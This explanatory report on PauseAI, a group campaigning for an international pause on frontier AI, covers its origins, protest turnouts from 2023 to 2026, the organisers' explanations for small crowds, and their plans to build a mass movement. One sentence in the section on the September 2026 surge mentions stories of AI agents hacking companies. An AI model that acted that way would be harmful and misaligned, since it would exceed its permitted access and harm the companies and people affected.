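# PauseAI on its small protests and its plan to build a mass movement

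## What PauseAI is and how many people have come to its protests

PauseAI is a volunteer-based protest and lobbying group that campaigns for a worldwide halt to the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time and the stronger ones companies are trying to build. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023, and it now has a presence in more than 15 countries. Its main concern is existential risk, the risk of an event that would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Polling has found wide public support for limits of this kind on AI, yet for three years PauseAI's protests drew between two and about 300 people. Its organisers have offered explanations for the small turnouts and have a plan to build a mass movement.

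### Origins and demand

Meindertsma was 31 and ran a software firm called Ontola when he started the group. *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels* (Volpicelli, 2023), a report for Politico, traced Meindertsma's worry to a talk by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, Meindertsma opened a group on the messaging application Discord, and he later put his job on hold to organise full-time. Volpicelli, writing on 24 May 2023, placed the launch a month earlier, but PauseAI's *About Us* page gives May. The group's early demands were to stop releasing ever more powerful systems and to get all governments to sign a treaty on AI. Neither idea was fringe at the time, and Elon Musk and other technology figures had called for a moratorium that March.

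PauseAI now calls for an international treaty to halt development of the most advanced general-purpose AI until its makers can show that it is safe and it is under democratic control. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Matilda da Rui, deputy director of the British group, and Maxime Fournes, who runs the international organisation, describe the end state as a global moratorium on training the most capable systems, with means of verification and a standing body to enforce it. PauseAI Germany's *Internationales Abkommen für eine sichere und kontrollierbare Entwicklung fortgeschrittener KI-Systeme* (2026), in the Bundestag's lobby register, gives a more detailed version. It calls for a ban under international law on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Governments would lift the ban only with a broad scientific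 consensus that development could proceed safely, and with strong public approval. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would license training runs above certain technical thresholds, and independent testers would examine systems before release. People could keep using existing chatbots under these proposals.

### Three organisations and a small budget

PauseAI Global, the international organisation, coordinates the national groups and gives new ones their initial funding. Fournes has led it since December 2025, and Meindertsma chairs its board. PauseAI UK, under its director Joseph Miller, has run the largest protests. It began as a division of PauseAI Global, but PauseAI is becoming a federation in which each national group is a separate legal entity and raises its own funds.

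Holly Elmore founded and leads PauseAI US. PauseAI lists it among the national chapters, but da Rui and Fournes call it "a distinct entity with a different leadership team and approach". It cooperates with the other groups only informally, so da Rui and Fournes's account of PauseAI's strategy and finances does not cover it.

PauseAI spends little for a group with global aims. Da Rui and Fournes estimate that it spent under $600,000 in its first three years, or about $200,000 a year across all countries. By early 2026, PauseAI UK's staff and activities cost around £100,000 a year, and PauseAI Global had covered all of this until then. When da Rui and Fournes appealed for funds in 2026, they expected the money to run out that October. Protests are cheap to hold. Two early ones in the United States cost about $2,000 each, not counting the organiser's pay or the attendees' time.

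### Turnout, protest by protest

Turnout here means the number of people physically present, not the number of members, online sign-ups or poll respondents. Nobody has kept an independent tally. The figures come from reporters, organisers and occasionally participants, and several protests have no figure.

PauseAI held what it counts as its first public action in Brussels on 23 May 2023. In its notice, PauseAI (2023) asked governments, and the EU in particular, to hold a summit on the risks of AI and to pause development until they were better prepared. It chose a Microsoft site because the company had put $13 billion into OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Volpicelli found five protesters there, one with a placard rejecting a 10% risk of extinction. The group's Discord had about 140 members at the time.

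London's first protest was even smaller. Miller told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that fellow campaigner Alistair Stewart organised it outside the offices of the AI company Google DeepMind, and that Miller was the only other person who came. It may have taken place before the Brussels protest, since Volpicelli mentions earlier protests in London and San Francisco.

On 21 October 2023, shortly before the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, PauseAI and its allies held protests in seven places across six countries. A participant in San Francisco estimated that 30 to 40 people came to the protest there. The participant already knew roughly 80% of them from the Bay Area's rationalist, effective altruist and AI-alignment circles, where worry about AI had been common for years. That leaves perhaps six to eight people from the wider public.

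PauseAI names countries but gives no head counts for its next two international protests. In May 2024, ahead of the AI summit in Seoul, it coordinated protests in thirteen countries, including Brazil, Germany and Norway. In February 2025, for the summit in Paris, it held what it describes as a larger global protest that included Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Protests held in many countries can still be very small. In Britain, which has one of the strongest chapters, no protest had reached 50 people by the spring of 2025.

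In June 2025 PauseAI protested again at Google DeepMind's London office, accusing the company of breaking its safety commitments. PauseAI called this its biggest protest yet. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a report on the following year's march, put the 2025 crowd at "just a few dozen people". An outside commenter who looked at the sign-ups and turnout estimated about 75, out of more than 100 who had registered. PauseAI also held its first training conference in London that June, with around 60 volunteers from various countries, so some of the protesters were probably visiting activists.

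The march of 28 February 2026 is the best documented of the protests, but estimates of its size also vary the most. It started at OpenAI's premises and went through King's Cross, also targeting Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) announced "more than 300" marchers. Transformer gave an estimate of 300 at the peak and a figure of 500 from the co-organiser, Pull the Plug, a new British group concerned with the harms AI already does. The two numbers need not conflict, because the 500 covers the whole day, including a discussion assembly after the march. A volunteer wrote in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) that "thousands" marched, which is hard to believe because the organisers had good reason to count generously and claimed only a few hundred. About half the marchers came with each group, so PauseAI brought only about 150.

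Two protests followed in September 2026, during a burst of news coverage about the danger of extinction. One was outside Downing Street, the British prime minister's residence. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) dates it to Wednesday 16 September, while Foot dates it to the Tuesday and doesn't say how many people came. The other, which PauseAI held in Berlin, was one of the first rallies of its kind in Germany. The Walsroder Zeitung covered it in *Warum die Sorge vor KI nur wenige Menschen auf die Straße treibt* ("Why worry about AI brings only a few people onto the streets", 2026).

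PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026) reports that about 90 people came to a second Berlin rally, held at the Brandenburg Gate on 1 November, the day before a government summit on digital policy. The timing was favourable because Chancellor Friedrich Merz had co-signed a declaration on controlling frontier models in September, and the digital minister had proposed an international oversight agency. The German group had 15 local branches by then, and 153 professors had signed its appeal for a treaty earlier in the year.

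The largest claimed turnout was in London on 21 November 2026. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports around 1,000 people and adds that PauseAI described the rally as its largest to date. This number also appears to be the group's own. The article was published two weeks after the rally and mentions it only in passing, as its subject is a separate march by Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug. *Londra'da yüzlerce eylemci yapay zeka düzenlemesi için Downing Sokağı'na yürüdü* (Haberler, 2026), a Turkish report published within hours of the event, reports that "hundreds" walked from the BBC to Downing Street. A crowd of 1,000 would be more than three times the size of February's, but "hundreds" could mean 400, which would be a modest increase.

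| Date | Place | People present | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2023 | Brussels, Microsoft | 5 | Volpicelli |
| 2023 | London, Google DeepMind | 2 | Miller, in Foot |
| 21 October 2023 | San Francisco | 30 to 40 | A participant |
| May 2024 | Thirteen countries, before the Seoul summit | No total given | PauseAI |
| February 2025 | Several countries, for the Paris summit | No total given | PauseAI |
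| June 2025 | London, Google DeepMind | A few dozen, or about 75 | Transformer; an outside commenter |
| 28 February 2026 | London, King's Cross | About 300; 500 over the whole day | PauseAI and Transformer; Pull the Plug |
| Mid-September 2026 | Berlin | "Few", in a headline | Walsroder Zeitung |
| 15 or 16 September 2026 | London, Downing Street | No figure | Foot |
| 1 November 2026 | Berlin, Brandenburg Gate | About 90 | PauseAI Deutschland |
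| 21 November 2026 | London, BBC to Downing Street | About 1,000, or "hundreds" | PauseAI, via Mills; Haberler |

Turnout in London has grown over the three years, but not with every protest. Miller said at the February march that every PauseAI protest was bigger than the last, but the commenter who estimated the June 2025 crowd also noticed a surprisingly low turnout in February 2025. Protests outside London have stayed small. Berlin drew 90 people in November 2026, which would have been a respectable turnout in London a year and a half earlier.

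### The public that stayed at home

Polling suggests that far more people sympathise with PauseAI's aims than attend its protests. *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023) summarised a survey of the British public that the polling company YouGov and the campaign group Control AI published in October 2023, the month of the San Francisco protest. Of those surveyed, 74% thought it crucial to prevent AI from exceeding human capabilities, and 60% backed a global ban on AI smarter than humans. Sixty per cent of British adults is more than 30 million people. The exact percentages deserve some caution, because Control AI wanted strict regulation and had an interest in the result, and the survey is now three years old. But even half that level of support would be more than 15 million people, compared with a protest crowd of a few dozen.

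The sign-ups of September 2026 are a closer comparison, because signing up takes at least some initiative. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people joined the British campaign within days. If that means at least 20,000, then at most about one in twenty of them marched to Downing Street in November, even if every marcher was one of these new supporters.

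## Why the organisers say turnout was low

PauseAI's organisers have explained their small crowds in five ways: people do not feel the danger, those most worried about AI dislike protesting, people keep their concerns to themselves, turnout depends on how much work goes into a protest, and turnout is the wrong thing to count. The organisers mostly offered these explanations while arguing about something else, such as funding or the lack of government action, so the explanations do not form one agreed account, and some contradict each other.

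### Too little sense of danger

PauseAI's *Theory of Change*, a page on the group's website, gives three reasons why there is no pause yet. It says that companies and countries are racing their rivals because leading brings money or power, that people underestimate how fast AI is improving, and that human psychology makes it hard to take in how bad the outcome could be. The page offers these as reasons for the lack of a pause, not for low turnout at protests, but the same reasoning would also explain small crowds, since someone who thinks AI could be catastrophic in fifty years has little reason to spend a Saturday protesting now.

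Benjamin Schmidt, co-lead of PauseAI Germany, used to think this way, according to the Walsroder Zeitung's article on the September rally in Berlin. As a computer science student ten or twelve years earlier, he thought superintelligence was possible but at least 50 years away. He assumed that nobody would be foolish enough to build a computer they could not control, and that other people would deal with it if somebody did. About two years ago, after the release of ChatGPT, he looked into AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the structure of proteins and other biomolecules, and the danger suddenly seemed close. He gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to campaign, and was surprised that few other people seemed interested.

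If a lack of urgency keeps people at home, turnout should rise when alarming news makes the danger seem near. Events in Germany tested this in September 2026, after the heads of large AI companies warned about superintelligence. The Protestant news agency epd reported in *Große Mehrheit für Pause in der KI-Entwicklung* (2026) ("Large majority for a pause in AI development") that most Germans now supported slowing AI down. Six weeks later, PauseAI Deutschland drew about 90 people to the Brandenburg Gate.

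PauseAI could answer that people who agree with a pollster do not necessarily feel afraid. That may be true, but it would make the explanation very hard to test, because any small crowd could be counted as proof that people were not frightened enough. Testing the explanation would require a measure of urgency that does not depend on turnout, and PauseAI has not offered one.

### Supporters who dislike protesting

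Elmore made a different argument in 2023, when she was trying to persuade people who already worked on AI safety to support public campaigning. She distinguished the "inside game" of working within the institutions you want to change from the "outside game" of putting public pressure on them. In her view, the field had learned only the inside game. Until ChatGPT came out, most people dismissed AI risk as science fiction, so quiet work by specialists was the only kind that could succeed, and the field's technically minded members preferred it anyway.

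Colleagues told Elmore that protesters would reflect badly on everyone in the field. They feared that AI companies would stop cooperating with safety researchers and that clumsy newcomers would upset relationships in Washington. She answered with an example from animal welfare, her previous cause. The meat producer Tyson Foods invested in a "clean meat" start-up even though the Humane League, another part of the movement, was campaigning against Tyson on social media.

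*Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy* shows how deep the dislike of advocacy went. The conversation was recorded by jacobjacob, a user of LessWrong, a forum popular with rationalists and AI safety researchers. Miles makes YouTube videos about AI safety and had joined one of Elmore's protests, outside Meta's San Francisco office, with a sign that read "Careful Now". He still instinctively felt that "advocacy is dumb", because protesters shout slogans that are too simple to be true. He thought there was at least a 20% chance that a policy he shouted for would make things worse. Elmore had sensed the same attitude in many others, and she suspected that some also feared for their job prospects at AI companies. By the end, Miles wanted somebody to do this work but did not want to do it himself.

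Other LessWrong users gave similar reasons before the international protest of October 2023. One objected that protests work equally well for bad causes, encourage an us-against-them mentality and take up time that people could spend on research. Another worried that regular protesters would find PauseAI's demand too mild, because it would only have stopped systems stronger than GPT-4, and would ask why the group wanted a pause and not a permanent stop. PauseAI therefore risked putting off both people who shared its fears and regular protesters.

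If this explanation is right, early crowds should be small and consist of the few insiders who overcame their distaste for protest. The San Francisco protest that month fits, since one participant already knew about 80% of the people there. But that also means almost everyone who came was a natural supporter of the movement, so such supporters' dislike of protest cannot be why the general public stayed away.

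AI safety researchers are also too few to make up a large march. By Miller's account, London has hundreds of them, and if every one had marched, they might have matched the crowd of February 2026. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a response to a violent attack that PauseAI condemned, places more emphasis on the lack of public involvement. It argues that a technical community raised the alarm before it had built a broad coalition to turn people's anxiety and anger into political action. Without that coalition, a movement's first protests would also be small.

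### Worry that stays private

Da Rui and Fournes think plenty of people are worried but keep quiet. Fournes used to work in quantitative finance, where he saw that a fund manager who loses money in the same year as everyone else usually keeps his clients, while one who loses money alone takes all the blame and his clients leave. Choosing a restaurant for a date works the same way. A packed but ordinary restaurant is safer than an empty one with a wonderful reputation, because if the meal in the empty one is bad, the person who picked it gets all the blame.

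The organisers argue that people, especially politicians, hesitate to voice concern about AI when few others do, much as diners avoid an empty restaurant. They say an organised movement would help because each person who spoke up would make it easier for the next, and the process could become self-sustaining.

A volunteer who helped found PauseAI Australia gave an example of this silence in a comment on their essay. The volunteer spent about six hours writing a first email to a politician, and at the meeting that followed, a member of the politician's staff said no constituent had ever raised AI with them. The volunteer found this hard to believe, because surveys showed that four fifths of people were concerned about AI's downsides and a fifth saw a risk of extinction within twenty years. The volunteer later concluded that people can be concerned without contacting a politician. In Tasmania,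 a single letter from another volunteer was enough to get an offer of a meeting.

If people stay silent because they feel alone, turnout should stay low for a long time and then jump once protests look normal. The growth in London fits this pattern, but it also fits most of the other explanations. Nobody has shown that the silent majority holds a strong view and is hiding it. Many people who tell pollsters they want AI slowed down may care more about rent or hospitals. Published polls have also shown majorities for strict limits since 2023, so anyone who follows the subject has had good reason to know that this opinion is common.

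### Organisers' time and money

When a commenter asked about the surprisingly low turnout at the London protest in February 2025, Miller replied that he had been busy and had put far less work into it than into other protests. He added that attendance is "always strongly correlated with the work spent organising".

Miller finds it easier to get sign-ups for a conference or a talk than for a protest, so PauseAI UK holds the two close together and invites the audience of one to the other. In early 2026 he counted about 20 volunteers who spent more than three hours a month helping behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 people who would fairly reliably turn up when asked. The second figure is close to the number of people PauseAI itself contributed to the London crowds in June 2025 and February 2026.

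Da Rui and Fournes say something similar about the whole federation. Around 200 people apply to volunteer every month, more than PauseAI can take in. More paid organisers should therefore mean bigger crowds.

The evidence from outside London is less encouraging. Elmore has said that attendance in San Francisco stayed at about 25 to 40 even as her group built much more infrastructure. In Germany, the November rally drew only about six people per local group. Even in London it is hard to tell cause from effect, because organisers probably work harder on a protest when they expect a large turnout. Miller concedes that comparisons between cities have "a million confounders". Miller, da Rui and Fournes were also asking for donations when they made these arguments, and a shortage of money is the one cause of low turnout that a donor can fix.

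### Whether turnout is the right measure

Meindertsma has argued that people pay too much attention to the protests. He wrote that they are the most visible part of PauseAI's work but a small part of it, and that most of its results came from "invisible volunteer lobbying". He had spent far more time emailing and meeting politicians and journalists than organising protests. He had also built a tool that helps volunteers write to their representatives and given several workshops on doing so. Protests support this work by attracting new volunteers and making PauseAI's name familiar to politicians.

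PauseAI adds that even small protests can get very good media coverage because the subject is relatively new. Only five people attended its first protest, in Brussels, but Politico reported on it. This advantage should shrink as protests about AI become familiar.

PauseAI does have some results from periods when its crowds were tiny, as it should if Meindertsma is right. In August 2025, two months after a few dozen people protested at Google DeepMind, more than 60 British politicians signed PauseAI UK's open letter to the company's head, Demis Hassabis. Miller believes three MPs used PauseAI's notes in their speeches in a debate on AI safety that December. The German group has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag. But lobbying events can have low turnout too. When PauseAI UK held a screening in Parliament of a documentary about AI legislation, two MPs, one member of the House of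 Lords and four or five staffers came.

In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), a PauseAI donor who looked into the research on protests found good evidence that peaceful protests help, but the best studies were of nationwide protests. The donor found no good evidence on small ones.

Turnout also matters for lobbying. Da Rui and Fournes describe PauseAI's protests as a way to signal the size and seriousness of its constituency, the voters organised enough for politicians to see and count. A small crowd so signals a small constituency. At PauseAI's conference in Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support. Lobbying had already persuaded her, but she still wanted the kind of support a large crowd would have shown.

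### Persuading the public or organising it

The organisers give different answers, sometimes in the same document, about whether the public still needs persuading. PauseAI says that public support is not the problem, since most people already want AI slowed down, but it also blames a lack of urgency and plans to make people aware of the risks. Da Rui and Fournes write that concern about AI is widespread and "almost entirely unorganised", but earlier in the same essay they write that most of the population is oblivious to catastrophic AI risk. Miller leaves most of the persuading to others. He expects AI progress itself to worry people, and sees PauseAI UK's job as using whatever concern already exists.

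This matters for how PauseAI spends its money, because persuading people requires publicity, while organising them requires staff and local groups.

The two claims can both be true if they refer to different worries. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other problems with AI. A volunteer who has handed out flyers for PauseAI reports that between a quarter and a half of passers-by are open to the idea of extinction risk, and that most of the others pay more attention to unemployment, military uses or deepfakes. So a majority can want AI slowed down while only a minority shares PauseAI's main fear. In that case, PauseAI cannot assume that the whole majority would march for its treaty if somebody organised them.

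The same volunteer got the most pushback from people who think social change is impossible. Da Rui and Fournes also name this fatalism as one of the forces that keep the AI race going. It may explain low turnout better than a lack of worry, because well-informed, frightened people can still see no point in marching. So far the evidence for this is anecdotal.

*Go Mobilize*, an essay from outside PauseAI, compared the first AI protests of 2023 with earlier protests against genetically modified crops. It concluded that a pause would be hard to win in the short run because the AI protesters lacked political allies. That conclusion doesn't address turnout, but people are probably more willing to march when somebody in power might listen.

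### Whether a small movement can start growing

All of these explanations allow for PauseAI to grow later, but a critic on LessWrong doubted that it would. Elmore had written there that small protests "are the only way to get to big protests". The critic replied that a protest movement without substantial growth for many months is "unlikely to start growing", and that having started it early brings little benefit. The critic had taken part in protests against SOPA, an American bill on online piracy, and against Stuttgart 21, a railway project in the critic's home town. Neither movement began with a long series of small protests. In the critic's experience, heavy media coverage and social media discussion come before big protests.

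Elmore answered that protests which seem to come from nowhere usually draw on years of earlier organising, and gave the Women's March as an example. Another commenter pointed out that southern Germany had a long history of environmental protest before Stuttgart 21. The same commenter said that the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 led to mass protests in Germany, which had a strong environmental movement, but to almost no reaction in other countries. The critic accepted that big protests need this kind of background, but said that it mostly does not consist of years of small protests.

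London is the best evidence against the critic's rule, because its protests stayed small for about two years and then grew. However, the largest one came two months after a burst of news coverage, as the critic would have expected. The comparison with Fukushima also fits, because London and Berlin both had protests after the warnings of September 2026, and London, which had the older and stronger PauseAI group, drew several times as many people that November. But two cities are limited evidence, and London also has Google DeepMind and far more people who work on AI safety.

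## How PauseAI plans to grow: one demand, trained organisers and readiness for a crisis

PauseAI plans to grow by campaigning for one demand, training volunteers who can train others, and keeping local groups ready to take in people who want to join after an alarming event. Da Rui and Fournes set out this plan in mid-2026, and such an event tested part of it a few months later.

### One demand

Da Rui and Fournes see the pause as a way to prevent catastrophe, and would back a better one if it emerged. But they think a movement "needs one clear, defensible demand" and cannot rally behind a carefully hedged list of policies. They cite as a warning Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 American protest movement, which people joined because they shared a grievance but which had no clear demand.

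Elmore made a similar case in 2023 by comparing slogans. She rejected "Align AI" because alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is too subtle for a short message. She thought "Regulate AI" could mean many conflicting things, while "Pause AI" was hard to misread in a harmful way. She also argued that a pause would stop every kind of harm from getting worse, from job losses to extinction, so people with different worries could all ask for it.

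Miller likes having the demand in the group's name. Campaigners can often gain in the short run by softening their demands, but a group called PauseAI cannot do that without people noticing. The name also brings in recruits, because people who start to worry about AI and look online tend to find the group. PauseAI UK still works on smaller measures, and in 2026 it was campaigning for a law on AI companies' liability for harm.

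Critics worry that others will take over the political will a mass movement creates. A commenter on da Rui and Fournes's essay relayed this argument from a private group chat, with the Interstate Commerce Commission, an early American railway regulator, as the example of a captured institution. A captured AI movement might leave the companies more entrenched. Da Rui and Fournes reply that a precise demand is harder to tamper with, especially if policy experts draft it well. Another commenter pointed out that the objection applies to any attempt at regulation, with or without a mass movement.

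Elmore also warned that pausing AI could become a partisan cause, a risk that a short slogan increases. She imagined Donald Trump saying that he wanted to "Pause AI" and his opponents turning against the idea overnight. Her remedy was a broad coalition that nobody could identify with one party, which is harder to build around a demand as strict as PauseAI's.

Grace (2026), in *Memo*, proposes a membership group called Firebell that takes the same idea further. People would join by endorsing one statement, that AI is a dire threat to humanity and an emergency, and would then spread that message. Grace expects a single statement to limit drift in the message and make it easier to police. But members would not have to agree on a treaty.

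### Whether extinction is the right message

The best evidence against PauseAI's main message comes from a randomised trial that Social Change Lab, a protest research group, ran in Britain in March 2026. Its 3,467 participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers then measured how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships scored 38, and human extinction came last with 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, so the trial measured some behaviour as well as opinion.

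The index ranks the harms against each other, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act. The trial also took place six months before warnings of extinction dominated the news, and people may react differently to a danger that AI researchers are discussing on television than to one they have just read about in a study. Hoes and Gilardi's results are more encouraging for PauseAI. In experiments with 10,800 British and American participants, they found that reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms.

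The trial tested reasons for acting, and PauseAI could keep its demand while giving people other reasons to support it. Miller already wants to present the risks as connected, with job losses and autonomous weapons as steps towards extinction. PauseAI's 2026 campaign, "AI is not just coming for your job", took the same approach in several countries. The French group ran a survey that Le Monde reported on, held demonstrations in three cities at once and recruited six partner organisations. Da Rui and Fournes also credit it with more than 1,000 emails to decision-makers, but they give no turnout for the demonstrations, so it is unclear from the campaign whether worries about jobs bring more people onto the streets.

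A wider appeal also brings in people with other priorities. The PauseAI Australia director estimated that about half of recruits care much less about extinction than about other harms, and called the risk of becoming a general anti-AI group "a real one". The Australian group therefore always brings conversations with politicians and journalists back to extinction. That may keep its lobbying consistent, but about half its recruits would then be supporting a message that is not their main concern.

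### Joint protests and rival ones

The London march of February 2026 was PauseAI's main experiment with a coalition. Its partner was Pull the Plug. Frieda Lurken, who had helped start Extinction Rebellion, set up that group with Harry Atkinson, who used to work in film. Pull the Plug wants legally binding citizens' assemblies, groups of ordinary people who would decide how AI should develop. According to its press release, PauseAI used the march to demand that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause.

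The marchers' reasons were even more varied. Transformer's reporter heard a lot about data centres and their use of water, and met picture-book authors with a flag calling AI "the thief of everything". A musician wanted licences for legitimate uses of AI. Fournes told the crowd that they had all reached the same conclusion, "slow down", which is a much looser demand than an international treaty. Da Rui and Fournes report that, at the assembly after the march, people who had come because of present harms supported a pause. They do not say how many, and they had an interest in seeing agreement.

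A critic in *What are some criticisms of PauseAI*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected to this kind of alliance. PauseAI, the critic wrote, was copying the climate movement without a similar scientific consensus behind it, and was trying to unite all opponents of AI, from "neo-Luddites" to campaigners on AI ethics. PauseAI's leaders are also wary of general anti-AI sentiment, and rule out allies they expect to foster violence. But PauseAI's guide to growing the movement tells members not to push other groups away over differences, and *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists PauseAI beside teachers' and actors' unions and Christian organisations.

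The turnout figures do not show that a broader demand draws more people. Joining with Pull the Plug roughly doubled the February crowd, but that only shows that two groups can bring more people than one. The closest comparison is between two London events. PauseAI's rally on 21 November drew hundreds of people, or perhaps 1,000, and the march held by Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion on 5 December drew hundreds. Extinction Rebellion had years of experience organising large protests, yet there is no sign that the march drew more people than the rally, and it may have drawn fewer. The "Freeze AI" walkout of 20 October is harder to compare, because people who take part in a walkout may never gather in one place.

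### Organisers who train organisers

PauseAI's guide describes how a stranger is meant to become an activist. Someone who hears about the group becomes a member by filling in a form on its website. A team of volunteers then contacts them and suggests a task. Members who commit time and sign an agreement become volunteers and join a team. Because a member may have done nothing except fill in the form, membership figures are weak evidence of how many people would come to a protest.

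The next step is what da Rui and Fournes call recursive organising, in which organisers train new organisers, who then train others. This lets PauseAI grow without hiring somebody for every new group. They take the idea from Ella Baker's organising in the American civil rights movement. If each organiser trained two more every year and nobody left, 20 organisers would become 180 after two years. If half left each year, there would be only 45.

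In Germany, a full-time volunteer who manages local groups helps a promising local leader plan a first event and travels to the city to help hand out flyers. The new group then takes part in a monthly call, and the national organisation tries to make sure the group would survive if its leader left. This matters because some early PauseAI groups collapsed when one or two people got busy or moved away.

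PauseAI has some evidence that training produces new groups. About 80 people from fifteen countries attended its conference in Brussels in February 2026, and within weeks some of them had founded PauseAI Belgium. The French group started ten local groups in roughly the first half of the year, employs its own staff and has more than 100 paying members. Paying shows more commitment than filling in a form, but 100 members is few for a country of nearly 70 million people. Roughly 200 people apply to volunteer each month, which shows interest, though da Rui and Fournes do not report how many become organisers.

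### The Freedom Summer study

Da Rui and Fournes argue that personal ties bring people into a movement more reliably than publicity does. They rely partly on the sociologist Doug McAdam's 1986 study of Freedom Summer, a 1964 campaign that took mostly white Northern students to Mississippi to help Black people register to vote. The work was dangerous, and three civil rights workers were murdered in Mississippi that June.

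McAdam used the application forms to compare 720 applicants who took part with 239 who withdrew after being accepted. Both groups strongly supported the campaign's aims. The forms also asked applicants to name people to keep informed about their summer, which let McAdam trace friendships between applicants. Those who took part had more close ties to other participants, belonged to more organisations and had more experience of civil rights activism.

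This supports part of PauseAI's plan. If a quarter of such committed applicants dropped out, many people who fill in a form about AI will too, and knowing somebody else who is going should help. But everyone in the study had already applied to spend a summer in Mississippi, which people without strong convictions would not have done, so the study cannot show that conviction matters less than friendship among the general public. A Saturday march in London also carries far less risk, and da Rui and Fournes accept that personal ties matter most when taking part demands a lot.

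Past activism also set McAdam's participants apart, and many PauseAI members have none. Miller considers this a strength because newcomers interest journalists and make the group more appealing to less political people. But their inexperience may also mean that more of them fail to turn up.

### Keeping control of the name

Fast growth makes it harder to keep local groups to the same message. Every chapter in PauseAI's federation adopts a few common documents, including a code of conduct, in return for a licence to use the PauseAI brand. PauseAI Global can revoke the licence, but chapters otherwise run their own campaigns. Local groups also pass important press requests to the international communications director. By mid-2026 PauseAI Global was still working to get control of the websites and social media accounts that chapters use.

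These rules do not apply to PauseAI US, despite its similar name. In *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, PauseAI broke with the group over Elmore's public attacks on people who work at or with AI companies. It argued that attacking people's character conflicts with its commitment to nonviolence and will not win over the people it needs. Elmore's defenders reply that people who knowingly help build something that could kill everyone deserve moral criticism, and that few others are willing to criticise them.

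### Money after October 2026

Da Rui and Fournes said that PauseAI Global needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million a year to grow as planned. The larger budget would include two more regional organisers, a policy director and a fundraiser. Fournes was more than 80% confident that, with ten times its current resources, PauseAI could build a large and effective movement in under two years, but he did not explain how he arrived at the 80%. PauseAI has had about $200,000 a year so far, so ten times that would be around $2 million a year.

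A commenter on the break with PauseAI US wrote that SFF, which funds AI safety work and was a likely source of money for PauseAI Global, had blocked all advocacy grants and had told the group it could not get one for this reason. The commenter partly blamed PauseAI US for the funders' anger.

PauseAI survived past October and held rallies in Berlin and London in November. But volunteers can run a rally without a paid executive team, so the rallies don't show that the gap has closed. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, a survey of campaign groups published four days after the London rally, Gates (2026) still considered the groups badly underfunded and wanted new money to reach them within weeks. Gates, who used to run one such group, Humans in Control, thinks a lack of money makes organisations too cautious to act when they have the chance.

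### The surge of September 2026

The last part of the plan depends on what the writers Mark and Paul Engler call a "moment of the whirlwind", when an event suddenly brings in far more people than a movement's usual supporters. Da Rui and Fournes expect such moments to be brief and think only a movement that already exists can use them. By mid-2026 they had built a rapid-response system to alert volunteers and had used it once, when Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos.

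The surge began with Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) dates his widely shared post on X to 9 September and reports that attention grew further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. IBTimes UK reports that another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. There had also been stories about AI agents hacking companies. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026), a TIME feature, credits Coxon's resignation with drawing public attention to AI safety, and Miller also thought it made the message "click".

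PauseAI could not have planned for this particular warning to succeed. Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that people had been saying much the same thing for years. The company heads' calls for a slowdown came close to what PauseAI had demanded of them in February, although a slowdown is weaker than a pause. But those calls followed an insider's resignation, and there is no sign that the march had persuaded the company heads.

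PauseAI reacted quickly, protesting outside Downing Street about a week after Coxon's post. *Crunch Time is Now*, a post on Fournes's LessWrong page, urged readers to do nothing for the next few days except contact journalists and politicians, support protests and speak out in public.

Foot does not say whether the tens of thousands of people who signed up in those days joined as members, signed a petition or subscribed to emails, which take very different amounts of commitment. An unrelated Care2 petition, *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, asked the US Congress for binding safety laws and collected 29,455 signatures. If PauseAI's sign-ups were similar, they showed that many people agreed with it and were willing to take a minute to sign.

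Even so, 20,000 sign-ups would be a hundred times the volunteer applications PauseAI normally received in a month, and it already had more applications than it could handle. It was well placed to collect names, but probably not to talk to each new supporter individually, which its own guide recommends.

The crowd at the London rally about ten weeks later was a small fraction of the number of sign-ups, but the two figures may cover different groups of people. People could sign up from anywhere in Britain, and perhaps from abroad, while a London rally mostly suits people who live nearby. Some who came may have been longer-standing members or never have signed up.

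Registrations for a particular protest are a better guide to turnout. For the February march, 227 people registered through PauseAI's page and about 150 of the marchers came with PauseAI, or roughly two for every three registrations. If that ratio held in November, a crowd of 1,000 would have needed about 1,500 registrations. Most of September's new supporters would then never have registered for the rally, and a local organiser or a friend who was going might have persuaded some of them to do so.

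The surge was a moment of the whirlwind online, but much less so on the streets. A crowd of 1,000 would be ten times the roughly 100 people Miller could fairly reliably count on in early 2026, but still small for a political march in London. Politicians did respond while attention was high. On the day Foot gives for the Downing Street protest, Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, told a trade union congress that the government had to "heed the warnings" and was ready to work with other countries. Care2 reported that, in Washington, Trump said he had no concerns about extinction and the Speaker of the House said Congress should not rush to regulate.

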